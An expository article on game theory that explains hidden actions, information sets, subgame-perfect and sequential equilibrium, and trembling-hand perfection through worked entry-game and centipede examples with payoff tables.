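# Subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium in two-player games with hidden actions

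## What is a hidden action, and why does Nash equilibrium allow too much?

In a sequential game, the players move one after another, and the second player often has to act with only partial knowledge of what the first has done. A hidden action is a move that the other player observes only in part, or not at all, before responding. For example, a regulator may decide whether to inspect a factory without having seen what the factory put down its drains, and a firm may respond to a new rival before it can tell how large a plant the rival has built.

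Such a game often has several Nash equilibria, the usual kind of solution, and some of them rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a test that also depends on what the players believe about moves they have not seen. Both tests work on the game tree.

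### The tree and what player 2 can see

A game tree begins at a single point, where one player moves. Each move is a branch to another point, where either a player moves or the game ends. Each ending gives both players a payoff, written as a pair such as (2,1) with player 1's payoff first. Payoffs are on a scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised in the 1940s, so that a player who faces uncertainty prefers the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the average weighted by probability.

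The tree contains every move, including those a player cannot see. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, gives the example of a professor who prints an exam on white and on pink paper, so that neighbours always hold different colours, and chooses whether to make the questions differ as well. A student who has not studied can hand in a blank paper and get a C, or copy from a good neighbour, which earns an A if the versions match and an F if they do not. The student decides after the professor, without knowing which choice the professor made, so the points that follow the professor's two choices lie in one information set. The same moves must be available at both points. Otherwise, as Hillas and Kohlberg point out in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, the player could work out the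 true point from the list of options.

A player may observe all, part or none of another player's move. Suppose player 1 picks a heart, a diamond, a spade or a club and lays it on the table, and player 2 then answers yes or no. If the card is face up, player 2 has four information sets of one point each. A game has perfect information if every information set contains only one point, as in chess. If player 2 can see only the card's colour, there are two information sets of two points each, one for the red suits and one for the black. If the card is face down, all four points are in one information set. A game tree represents simultaneous moves in the same way, because it doesn't matter who acts first when the second player sees nothing.

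Player 2 may also receive a noisy signal. For example, a lamp might light up red or black once the card is down, showing the true colour nine times in ten. Chance then moves after player 1 and before player 2. Player 2 has one information set for each colour of the lamp, and each set contains a point for every card, because either card can produce either colour. The light is still evidence about the card. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a point, given that play has reached its information set, is the probability of reaching that point divided by the probability of reaching the set. If player 1 lays a red card with probability 0.2, the probability that the card is red and the lamp shows red is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the card is black and the lamp shows red is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. On seeing red, player 2 should therefore put the chance of a red card at 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

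A hidden action differs from a hidden type, which is a fact about a player determined by chance. In Kuhn poker, the running example in MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), chance deals each of two players one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Each player's card is a hidden type, and a player with the queen knows before anyone bets that the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. In the exam, by contrast, the professor's strategy determines the probability that the two versions differ, so the student has to infer it from the professor's incentives, which depend in turn on how likely students are to copy.

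### Strategies as complete plans

A strategy specifies a move for every information set at which the player might have to act. In the card game, player 2 has sixteen strategies if the card lies face up, four if only its colour shows, and two if it lies face down. A player's strategy therefore cannot depend on information the player will not have when acting. Bonanno imagines an employer who phones one of two candidates, calls the other if the first declines, and never tells either candidate whether she was called first. A candidate might want to accept if she was called first and refuse if she was called second, but she has no such strategy because both calls put her at the same information set.

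The plan must be complete, including moves at points that the player's own earlier choice rules out. Bonanno suggests that a cautious player might want to be prepared for mistakes in carrying out the plan. On another reading, a strategy describes what the opponent expects the player to do, and those expectations matter even for moves that never happen.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a lottery over complete plans, which the player runs once before the game. A behaviour strategy is a separate lottery at each information set. Suppose a player first chooses a or b and, after b, may have to choose between e and f. One of Bonanno's mixed strategies puts probabilities 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 5/12 on the plans ae, af, be and bf. It therefore picks b with probability 7/12 and, given b, picks e with probability 2/7. A behaviour strategy with these two probabilities makes every ending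 of the game as likely as the mixed strategy does.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this translation always works for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what she knew or did earlier. It can fail for a forgetful player. Suppose a player chooses a or b, forgets the choice, and then chooses c or d. A mixed strategy can produce ac half the time and bd half the time. A behaviour strategy cannot, because it randomises separately at each choice, so a player who sometimes plays a and sometimes plays d will sometimes produce ad. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state Kuhn's theorem, a player has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy. In the entry games below, each player moves only once and so has perfect recall, which means they can use either kind of strategy.

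### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other, judged from the start of the game. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives one standard rationale, which is that if the players know what a theory of rational play prescribes for each of them, no player should gain by departing from it.

Hillas and Kohlberg use this small game, in which player 1 picks the row and player 2, who sees nothing, picks the column:

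| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, because player 2 wants R against T and L against B, while player 1 wants T against L and B against R. Let y be the probability of L. Player 1 is indifferent between the rows when 2y = 1 − y, so y = 1/3. Let x be the probability of T. Player 2 is indifferent between the columns when 1 − x = x, so x = 1/2. These probabilities form the only equilibrium, with expected payoffs of 2/3 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2. On a reading that Hillas and Kohlberg associate with Robert Aumann, the 1/3 represents player 1's uncertainty about what player 2 will do, so neither player has to randomize.

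Concealment matters here because if player 2 could see the row, they would choose R after T and L after B, and player 1 would get 0 either way.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Many games have more than one, and some of these equilibria are strange.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium allows too much even in games without hidden actions. Suppose Player 1 either stays Out of a market, which gives payoffs of (0,2), or comes In. Player 2 sees this choice. If Player 1 comes In, Player 2 either fights, which gives (−1,0), or yields, which gives (2,1).

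In with Yield and Out with Fight are both Nash equilibria. If player 2 would fight, player 1 gets −1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so Out is the best reply. If player 1 stays out, player 2 gets 2 regardless of how they plan to respond to entry, so Fight is also a best reply. Out remains a best reply if player 2 fights with any probability f of at least 2/3, because player 1's expected payoff from entering, −f + 2(1 − f) = 2 − 3f, is then at most 0.

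This second equilibrium is hard to believe. Once player 1 has entered, player 2 gets 0 from fighting and 1 from yielding, regardless of any earlier announcement. Player 1 can foresee that player 2 will yield, and so should enter. Bonanno calls such a threat incredible, though "non-credible" is the more common term. The argument assumes that player 2 has no means of commitment, a condition that van Damme makes explicit. A contract that fined player 2 more than 1 for yielding would make the threat credible, but it would also change the payoffs and hence the game.

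Nash equilibrium allows the threat because it requires each player's strategy to be optimal only from the start of play. A bad move at a point that play reaches with probability zero does not lower a player's expected payoff. Hillas and Kohlberg describe the result as a pair of irrational assessments that make each other look rational. Player 1 stays out for fear of a fight, and player 2 can plan to fight without lowering their expected payoff because player 1 stays out.

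Selten used a story about a chain store to examine whether a store could gain by fighting one entrant to deter the next. Bonanno works through it for two towns. The store earns $5 million in a town that nobody enters, $2 million in one where it shares the market and nothing in one where it fights. If a fight in the first town kept the second entrant away, the store would earn $5 million in total, against $4 million for sharing twice. But there is no later entrant to deter in the second town, so the store would share there. The second entrant knows this and enters anyway, so the store gains nothing by fighting the first. Van Damme reports that even people who accept this logic tend not to be persuaded by it, and that Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to actual behaviour. That doubt concerns repeated encounters, though. The case against the threat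 looks strong in a single encounter with nobody watching and no contract.

### The hidden entry game

In the hidden entry game, player 1 chooses Out or one of two ways to enter, A or B. Player 2 learns whether player 1 has entered, but not which way, and then fights or yields.

| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| A | −1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let f again be the probability of Fight. Player 1 gets 0 from Out, 2 − 3f from A and 1 − 2f from B. A gives 1 − f more than B, so B matches A only when player 2 is certain to fight, and then both give −1 and Out is better. B is therefore never a best reply. It is also strictly dominated, which means that some other strategy does better against everything the opponent might do. A lottery that plays Out with probability 1/4 and A with probability 3/4 gives −0.75 against Fight and 1.5 against Yield, while B gives −1 and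 1.

That leaves A and Out. If player 1 plays A with positive probability, player 2's only best reply is Yield, and player 1's only best reply to Yield is A. So A with Yield is an equilibrium, with payoffs (2,1). If player 1 is certain to play Out, player 2 gets 2 regardless, so every f is a best reply. Out is a best reply for player 1 when 2 − 3f ≤ 0, so Out is an equilibrium together with any probability of Fight from 2/3 to 1, with payoffs (0,2). At f = 2/3, player 1 is indifferent between Out and A but cannot mix them in equilibrium, because any chance of A would make player 2 choose Yield. There are no other Nash equilibria.

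The threat behind the Out equilibria is as empty as the earlier one, because fighting gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and yielding gives 1, whether player 1 chose A or B. Bonanno, discussing a similar game, observes that a move can be strictly dominated as a choice without being strictly dominated as a strategy. Fight is such a move. It is worse than Yield once player 2 has to act, but as a strategy chosen at the start, it does equally well if player 1 stays out.

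In the first entry game, we could rule out the threat by asking what was best for player 2 at the single point where player 2 moves. Player 2 now has two such points and cannot tell which one play has reached. As van Damme explains, the expected payoff from an information set with several points is not well defined without probabilities for those points. If player 1 chooses A with probability a and B with probability b, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of a/(a + b) at player 2's information set. In the Out equilibria, a and b are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. Milchtaich describes this problem at any information set that equilibrium play should never reach. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten wrote that his own first definition had not removed every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. On what grounds, then, can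 a theory reject the Out equilibria when player 2 cannot see player 1's move?

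## What does subgame perfection rule out, and why do hidden actions weaken it?

Subgame perfection does not rule out the Out equilibria. It restricts play only in subgames, the parts of the tree that could stand alone as games, and the only subgame of the hidden entry game is the whole game.

Selten arrived at the test while studying oligopoly. The Chinese University Bulletin (2003) traces his 1965 paper, on a model with demand inertia, to his experimental work. Demand inertia means that a firm's sales depend on past sales as well as current prices, so a price war today affects later periods. A Nash equilibrium of such a game can include foolish prices for the periods after a firm departs from the plan, because nobody expects that to happen. Selten required the firms' strategies to be in equilibrium in those periods too. He did not foresee how often others would quote the paper, almost exclusively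 for this definition.

Selten first used the word "perfect" for an equilibrium that met the requirement. Ten years later, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he withdrew the word as premature. The 1965 definition excluded bad behaviour in subgames that play never reaches, but could still allow it in unreached parts of the tree that are not subgames. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter one, which allows for small mistakes by the players.

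### What counts as a subgame

A subgame starts at a single point that the player about to move can identify, contains everything that can follow that point, and splits no information set. Bonanno tests for this by drawing an oval around the starting point and everything after it, then checking whether the line cuts through an information set. The whole game always passes, and Bonanno calls any smaller part that passes a proper subgame.

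In the hidden entry game, no subgame can start at the point after A, because player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but cannot tell whether player 1 chose A or B.

A subgame must include everything that follows its starting point. Otherwise, after player 1 enters, we could define a subgame that includes Fight but leaves out Yield. Fight would then be player 2's best available move, and subgame perfection would not rule out the empty threat to fight.

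A subgame cannot split an information set, even if it starts at a point that the player moving there can identify. Slantchev's *Game Theory* (2008) gives an example. Chance gives player 1 either a pocket guide to game theory or a *Star Trek* manual. Player 1 looks at the book and either keeps it or wraps it and offers it to player 2, who must accept or refuse without knowing which book it is. Player 1 knows when she holds the guide, but a subgame starting there would include player 2's decision about a wrapped guide and exclude the decision about a wrapped manual. Player 2 can't tell those two decision points apart, so they are in the same information set and no subgame can start there. Treating this part of the tree as a separate game would wrongly assume that player 2 knows the book is the guide.

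A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy pair that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game.

### Working backward

Suppose we keep the payoffs of the hidden entry game but let player 2 see whether player 1 chose A or B. The tree now has three subgames: the whole game, the part after A and the part after B.

We solve the smallest subgames first. After A, player 2 gets 0 from Fight and 1 from Yield, so player 2 yields, and we replace that subgame with the payoffs (2,1). Player 2 faces the same comparison after B, so we replace that subgame with (1,1). Player 1 then chooses between 0 from Out, 2 from A and 1 from B, and picks A. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore A, with Yield after both kinds of entry.

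Without randomising, the observed game has four Nash equilibria:

| Player 1 | Player 2 after A | Player 2 after B | Payoffs | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yield | Yield | 2, 1 | Yes |
| A | Yield | Fight | 2, 1 | No |
| B | Fight | Yield | 1, 1 | No |
| Out | Fight | Fight | 0, 2 | No |

Subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight all entry, as it should. It also rules out the threat to fight only A, which would push player 1 into the less profitable way of entering. Finally, it rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A and player 2 plans to fight B. That equilibrium has the same payoffs as the one that survives, and it fails only because of what player 2 would do after B, which player 1 never chooses in it.

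This procedure, backward induction, extends to any finite tree. We take a smallest subgame, find a Nash equilibrium of it, replace the subgame with that equilibrium's payoffs, and repeat until we reach the start. If a subgame has several equilibria, we run the procedure once for each. Hillas and Kohlberg give a short proof that the result is always subgame perfect. If it weren't, there would be a smallest subgame in which some player could gain by changing strategy. But that player already chooses optimally in every subgame inside it, and chose the remaining moves to be optimal given those choices, so no gain is possible. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium when players may randomise, so each step can be completed and every finite game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course that with perfect information nobody needs to randomise, and that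 the equilibrium is unique except for special payoffs such as ties.

Subgame perfection can also work when a subgame has a hidden action inside it. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, player 1 can end the game at once with payoffs of (5,4). If player 1 declines, player 2 sees this, and player 1 then picks a row while player 2 picks a column without seeing the row:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
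| U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

A subgame starts where player 1 picks the row, because both points in player 2's information set come after it. The subgame has equilibria at U with L and at D with C, as well as equilibria in which player 2 picks R and player 1 plays U with a probability between 1/2 and 3/5. Player 1 gets 8, 7 or 6 in these equilibria, which is always more than 5, so player 1 declines the 5 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 takes the 5 and player 2 plans to play L and C half the time each, since declining would then give player 1 at most 4. It is not subgame perfect, because player 2's plan is not part of any equilibrium of the subgame. The game has no dominated strategies, so eliminating them would not rule out this Nash equilibrium.

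### Why the hidden entry game escapes

The hidden entry game has three points at which a player moves: the start, the point after A and the point after B. The only subgame is the whole game, which begins at the start. A subgame can't begin after A or after B alone, because it would contain only half of player 2's information set, and it can't begin at both points together, because it needs a single first point.

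The whole game is therefore its only subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. This includes the Out equilibria, even though Yield gives player 2 a higher payoff than Fight after either kind of entry. When player 2 could see the move, that comparison was enough to rule out the threat to fight.

Slantchev gives a similar game in which player 2's payoffs depend on the hidden move. Player 1 chooses U, M or D, and D ends the game with payoffs (1,3). After U or M, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which one player 1 chose. L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 after U and 2 after M, while R gives 0 and 1. If player 2 thinks U has probability p, L gives an expected payoff of 2 − p and R gives 1 − p, so L is better by 1 for every p. But D with R is a Nash equilibrium, because when player 2 plays R, player 1 gets 1 from D and at most 0 from U or M. The game has no proper subgames, so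 this equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

The same problem arises with the wrapped books, although there chance determines the hidden fact. Player 2 gets 1 from accepting the guide and 0 from refusing it, and 0 from accepting the manual and −1 from refusing it, so accepting is better by 1 whichever book is wrapped. But if player 2 plans to refuse, player 1 never offers a gift, because a refusal would lower player 1's payoff by 1. With no gift to refuse, the plan doesn't lower player 2's payoff. Wolitzky concludes that subgame perfection is too permissive in most games with imperfect information, because they have few proper subgames or none.

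Partial observation may not strengthen subgame perfection much. In the card game from the previous section, if the card is face up, player 2 can tell which of four points in the tree she has reached, so the tree has four proper subgames. If she sees only the colour, that information still helps her, but the tree has no proper subgames and subgame perfection is as weak as it would be with the card face down.

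### When player 2 can identify only one of the moves

Suppose player 1 has three ways to enter. Player 2 can identify A but cannot tell B from C.

| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| A | −1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| C | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 now has two information sets, one containing only the point after A and the other containing the points after B and C. The point after A starts a proper subgame, where subgame perfection requires player 2 to yield. Player 1 can therefore get a payoff of 2 by choosing A, so player 1 does not stay out in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 can still stay out in a Nash equilibrium, for example if player 2 plans to fight all entry.

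No subgame starts at B or at C, because player 2 sees that player 1 has chosen one of them but not which. Let g be the probability that player 2 then fights. Player 1 gets 3 − 4g from B and 1 − 2g from C. C is never worth choosing, since it gives at most 1 and A gives 2. B is at least as good as A when 3 − 4g ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1/4.

This leaves two kinds of subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one, player 2 always yields and player 1 chooses B, with payoffs (3,1). In the other, player 2 yields after A but fights with probability at least 1/4 after B or C, and player 1 chooses A, with payoffs (2,1). Fighting would lower player 2's payoff by 1 after either B or C, so the threat that deters player 1 from choosing B is no more credible than a threat to fight after A. Subgame perfection doesn't rule it out because player 2 cannot distinguish B from C. To rule it out, we would have to test player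 2's reply at the information set itself, whether or not a subgame starts there.

### Objections to working backward

Some game theorists doubt backward induction even when every move is visible. They mainly object to its assumption that players will be rational after a move that no rational player would have made.

The centipede game shows the problem. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and player 1 moves first. In Slantchev's version, the payoffs from stopping at each of the six moves are (2,1), (1,3), (4,2), (3,5), (6,4) and (5,7), and if nobody stops they are (8,6). At the last move, player 2 prefers 7 to 6 and stops. Player 1 foresees this and stops one move earlier to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so player 1 stops at the start and gets 2, although both players would get much more if they continued until near the end.

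Suppose player 1 continues. Player 1 stops at once in every Nash equilibrium of this game, so player 2 has evidence that player 1 is not following any of them. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, asked of a related game whether player 2 should ignore such evidence. The answer affects player 2's choice here. Stopping gives player 2 a payoff of 3. Continuing gives 2 if player 1 stops next and at least 5 otherwise, so player 2 should continue if the chance that player 1 stops next is below 2/3.

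A player might even gain by making a move that backward induction rules out. *A Paradox of Sequential Rationality* (Rasmusen 2009) describes a game in which player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2 or make a risky move and threaten to ruin both players unless player 2 gives way. Backward induction implies that player 2 should ignore the threat, so player 1 should take the 2. But if player 1 makes the risky move anyway, player 2 may conclude that player 1 is irrational enough to carry out the threat, and give way. Player 1 then gets 3 instead of 2.

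This objection is weak in the entry games, because player 1 never moves again after entering. Player 2 has no future behaviour to predict and does better by yielding even if player 1 is irrational.

For longer games, Hillas and Kohlberg offer a partial defence. They concede that it doesn't matter what would happen after a plainly irrational move, such as giving up a payoff of 3 for a part of the tree where the most one can get is 2. In other cases, we can't tell whether a move is irrational until we have worked out what would follow. They propose assuming that a rational player made the move, then considering every reasonable way play could continue. If the player would gain in all of them, the move was not irrational, and we should reject the equilibrium that excluded it. Entry passes this test because player 2 would yield. In the centipede game, player 1 would get only 1 by continuing if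 play after that were rational, so the test supports stopping at once, and we need not claim to know what player 2 would do after a surprise. Philip Reny and others have explored dropping the assumption of rationality after every deviation, which leaves few restrictions beyond those of Nash equilibrium.

Another reply treats an unexpected move as a slip. If slips at different points are independent, a past slip is no evidence about future play, and player 2 can keep reasoning backward. This is plausible for one unexpected move. But Slantchev imagines a 40-move centipede game in which each player has already continued ten times. It's hard to believe that all twenty moves were slips, and Slantchev is more inclined to read them as a sign that the players will continue again.

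Rosenthal proposed to keep working backward but attach a probability to each later move, as one would with the weather. In one illustration, a player takes the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in expected payoff. In the six-move game above, this rule gives a 0.10 probability of continuing at the last move, rising to 0.22, 0.36, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.92 at successively earlier moves. Small doubts about the end of the game therefore reverse the prediction at the beginning. Rosenthal admitted that this formula was hard to believe, and he had no general method for finding the probabilities, which is a serious gap in a theory meant to replace equilibrium.

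Doubt can also matter in a short game if one player has much more at stake than the other. Rosenthal asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on player 2, who could either give them $1 million and take $1 or leave both with nothing. Most would accept less than $1 million for certain rather than gamble, even when told that player 2 was very sensible. Doubt matters less in the observed entry game, where A remains better than Out until the chance of a fight reaches 2/3.

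Subgame perfection also requires the players to expect the same equilibrium in each subgame, even if there are several. Slantchev questions whether they would, and hidden actions make this difficulty worse. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game with the sure payoff of 5, player 1 might decline it and play U, hoping for 8, while player 2 plays C, hoping for 6. Both would get nothing. A player 1 who thinks L and C equally likely expects at most 4 from declining and has good reason to take the 5, the choice that subgame perfection rejected.

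## How does sequential equilibrium work?

Sequential equilibrium requires player 2's reply to be optimal at the information set where player 2 moves, even if no subgame starts there. The best reply can depend on how likely player 2 thinks each point in the set is, so Kreps and Wilson made beliefs part of the solution. A candidate equilibrium has to specify what each player would do and believe at every information set, including those that play should never reach.

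Selten's 1975 concept already covered unreached information sets by supposing that players make small mistakes. But it is hard to verify that a Nash equilibrium meets Selten's condition. Cao and Dang (2025) write in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* that one purpose of the 1982 paper was to make checking easier.

### The definition

Let σ be a pair of behaviour strategies, one for each player. Let μ be a system of beliefs, which assigns a probability μ(x) to each point x in every information set h, so that the probabilities within each set add up to 1. The pair (σ, μ) is called an assessment. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is sequentially rational and consistent.

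Sequential rationality concerns the strategies. Write uᵢ(σ | x) for player i's expected payoff when play starts at x and follows σ. At an information set h, player i's expected payoff is the average of these, weighted by belief:

Uᵢ(σ, μ | h) = Σ μ(x) · uᵢ(σ | x), summed over the points x in h.

An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the player who moves there cannot raise their expected payoff for the rest of the game by switching to another strategy, holding the beliefs and the opponent's strategy fixed.

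Consistency concerns the beliefs. Call a strategy pair completely mixed if every move at every information set has positive probability. Play then reaches every point with positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief everywhere. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if some sequence of completely mixed pairs σ¹, σ², σ³, … converges to σ and, for every information set h and every point x in it,

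μ(x) = lim P(x | σᵏ) / P(h | σᵏ) as k grows,

where P(x | σᵏ) is the probability that play reaches x under σᵏ.

At an information set that play reaches in equilibrium, this limit is the belief given by Bayes' rule. At an unreached set, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the definition uses the limit of a ratio of small probabilities instead. Suppose player 1 means to stay out but slips into A with probability ε and into B with probability 3ε. The belief that player 1 chose A is ε/(ε + 3ε) = 1/4 however small ε is, so the limit is also 1/4.

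How much consistency restricts beliefs depends on what is hidden. In an example from Cao and Dang, chance picks a, b or c with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Player 1 doesn't see the result and either stops or continues. If player 1 continues after b or c, player 2 moves without knowing which of the two it was. Suppose player 1 plans to stop for certain but might continue by mistake. Player 1 can't tell b from c, so the mistake is equally likely after each and doesn't change their relative likelihood. The only consistent belief is therefore 1/4 for b and 3/4 for c. If the hidden fact is instead whether player 1 chose A or B, and player 1 planned to choose neither, the two mistakes can have any ratio of probabilities, so consistency doesn't restrict player 2's belief.

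The definition of consistency has never been popular, even with Kreps and Wilson, who wrote it. Cao and Dang report that the two asked what the right definition ought to be, and that Kreps later said "a lot of bodies are buried" in it. Bonanno objects that the condition is topological and that its interpretation is unclear. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), Kreps and Ramey showed that one of the original paper's claims about consistent beliefs was false. The condition is easy to apply in the entry games, though.

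### Checking a candidate

To check whether a strategy pair is part of a sequential equilibrium, we can proceed as follows.

1. Write out both strategies in full, including replies at information sets that play should not reach.
2. Compute the probability of each point. Wherever an information set has positive probability, Bayes' rule fixes the belief.
3. At each unreached set, find the beliefs that would make the planned move optimal. If there are none, the candidate fails.
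4. Look for a single sequence of slips that produces suitable beliefs at all the unreached sets together. If no sequence does, the candidate fails.
5. Check that every move is optimal given these beliefs and the opponent's strategy, working from the end of the tree to the start.

In a longer game, the last step only requires testing one move at a time. If beliefs are consistent, a player's beliefs at later information sets follow from that player's earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule. So if a plan to change several moves looks profitable at an early information set, at least one of those changes must also look profitable when the player comes to make it.

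Finding the sequence of slips is usually the hardest step because the definition doesn't include a method for constructing one. In the hidden entry game, player 2 has only one information set and player 1's is the start of the game, so only one ratio matters.

### The hidden entry game

In the Out equilibria of the hidden entry game, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to fight with probability at least 2/3. Bayes' rule does not determine what player 2 would believe after seeing entry, so let m be the probability that player 2 would then assign to A, with 1 − m assigned to B.

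Fight gives player 2 an expected payoff of 0, since it pays 0 after either move. Yield gives m × 1 + (1 − m) × 1 = 1. Yield is better for every m, so playing Fight with positive probability is not optimal under any belief. The Out equilibria therefore all fail at the third step, and we don't need to check which beliefs are consistent.

Player 2 must therefore yield, so player 1 gets 0 from Out, 2 from A and 1 from B. Player 1 picks A, play reaches player 2's information set, and Bayes' rule gives m = 1. In the only sequential equilibrium, player 1 plays A and player 2 yields, certain that player 1 played A. The payoffs are (2,1).

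The same reasoning applies to the version with three ways to enter, where player 2 can identify A but can't tell B from C. After either B or C, player 2 gets 1 more from yielding than from fighting, so player 2 yields at both information sets. Player 1 then chooses B for a payoff of 3. This rules out the equilibria in which player 1 chooses A because player 2 threatens to fight.

### The belief-dependent entry game

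In the belief-dependent entry game, player 1 again chooses Out, A or B, and player 2 sees only that player 1 has entered. Player 2's best reply now depends on whether player 1 chose A or B.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 2 wants to play L after A and R after B. If player 2 assigns probability m to A, the expected payoff is m from L and 1 − m from R. L is therefore optimal when m ≥ 1/2, R is optimal when m ≤ 1/2, and player 2 may mix only when m = 1/2.

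Let r be the probability of R. Player 1 gets 2 from Out, 3 − 2r from A and 1 − r from B. B gives at most 1, which is less than Out gives, so player 1 never chooses it. A is at least as good as Out when r ≤ 1/2.

Suppose player 1 enters with positive probability. Player 1 must be entering with A, so Bayes' rule gives m = 1 and player 2 plays L. Player 1 then gets 3 from A, and so enters for certain. This gives the equilibrium (A, L), with payoffs (3,1).

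Suppose instead that player 1 stays out. This is optimal only if r ≥ 1/2, and player 2 must hold a belief that justifies such an r. If player 2 would play R for certain, any m from 0 to 1/2 justifies this. If player 2 would mix, m must be exactly 1/2.

All of these beliefs are consistent. For any m strictly between 0 and 1, let player 1 slip into A with probability mε and into B with probability (1 − m)ε. The belief in A is then m for every ε. For m = 0, let player 1 slip into A with probability ε² and into B with probability ε. The belief in A is then ε²/(ε² + ε) = ε/(1 + ε), which goes to 0 as ε goes to 0.

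The full set of sequential equilibria is therefore:

| Player 1 | Probability of R | Player 2's belief in A | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| Out | 1 | anything from 0 to 1/2 | 2, 2 |
| Out | at least 1/2 but below 1 | exactly 1/2 | 2, 2 |

The only subgame is the whole game, so the subgame-perfect equilibria are the Nash equilibria. In any Nash equilibrium where player 1 enters, player 1 plays A and player 2 plays L. If player 1 stays out, player 2 gets 2 whatever r is, so any r is a best reply. Out is a best reply for player 1 when r ≥ 1/2. These are exactly the strategy pairs in the table, so sequential equilibrium rules out none of the subgame-perfect equilibria in this game.

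The table contains infinitely many assessments, but they lead to only two outcomes, Out and A followed by L. Having finitely many outcomes is typical. Van Damme cites a theorem of Kreps and Wilson that for almost all payoffs a game has only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes. Every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the same is true of sequential equilibrium outcomes.

The belief that supports Out is strange. Player 2 has to think that a player who has entered is at least as likely to have chosen B as A, even though B gives player 1 less than either A or Out, whether player 2 plays L or R. Consistency allows this belief because it treats entry as a mistake and doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely.

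### Existence and the link to subgame perfection

Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson derived this from the existence of Selten's perfect equilibria, and their argument directly uses the slips (the small probabilities that players choose actions they didn't intend).

We can restrict the game so that every move at every information set has a probability of at least 1/k, for some large number k. We then treat each information set as if a separate agent moved there, with the payoffs of the player whose set it is. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees that this restricted game has an equilibrium σᵏ. Since every move has positive probability, Bayes' rule gives beliefs μᵏ at every information set.

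The strategies and beliefs are lists of probabilities between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of the pairs (σᵏ, μᵏ) converges to a limit (σ, μ) as k grows. This limit is consistent by construction.

The limit (σ, μ) is also sequentially rational. Suppose σ gave positive probability to a move that was worse than another at the same information set, given μ. Expected payoffs change continuously with strategies and beliefs, so the move would also be worse in every restricted game with k large enough. The player would then use it with only the minimum probability 1/k, which goes to 0, so σ could not give it positive probability. Since no player can gain by changing a move at a single information set, no player can gain by changing moves at several.

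Every sequential equilibrium is also subgame perfect. If one were not, some player could gain by changing strategy within a subgame starting at a point x. That player's first move after x may come at any of several information sets, and how often play reaches each one depends only on chance and the other player. The gain is therefore an average of the gains at those sets, so at least one of them must be positive, which sequential equilibrium rules out.

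Under sequential rationality, no player can gain by deviating at any information set, given the belief held there. Consistency guarantees that this belief matches the probabilities within the subgame. The subgame contains the whole of each such information set, so the probability of reaching any point in the set is the probability of reaching the subgame's first node, x, times the probability of getting from x to that point. The probability of reaching x cancels in Bayes' rule, even if it goes to 0 along the sequence. The belief is therefore the one that Bayes' rule would give if the game had started at x. A weaker condition that applied Bayes' rule only at information sets reached in equilibrium would not guarantee this match.

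### Trembling-hand perfection

Selten's own solution to the problem of unreached information sets uses the same slips but puts stricter requirements on the strategies. In van Damme's account, a player at each information set has a small probability of "momentary insanity", in which case an unspecified psychological mechanism picks the move, and every move has some chance of being picked. Slips at different information sets are independent. The players know about these slips and choose the best intended moves in light of them. A strategy pair is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or simply a perfect equilibrium, if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of slips goes to zero.

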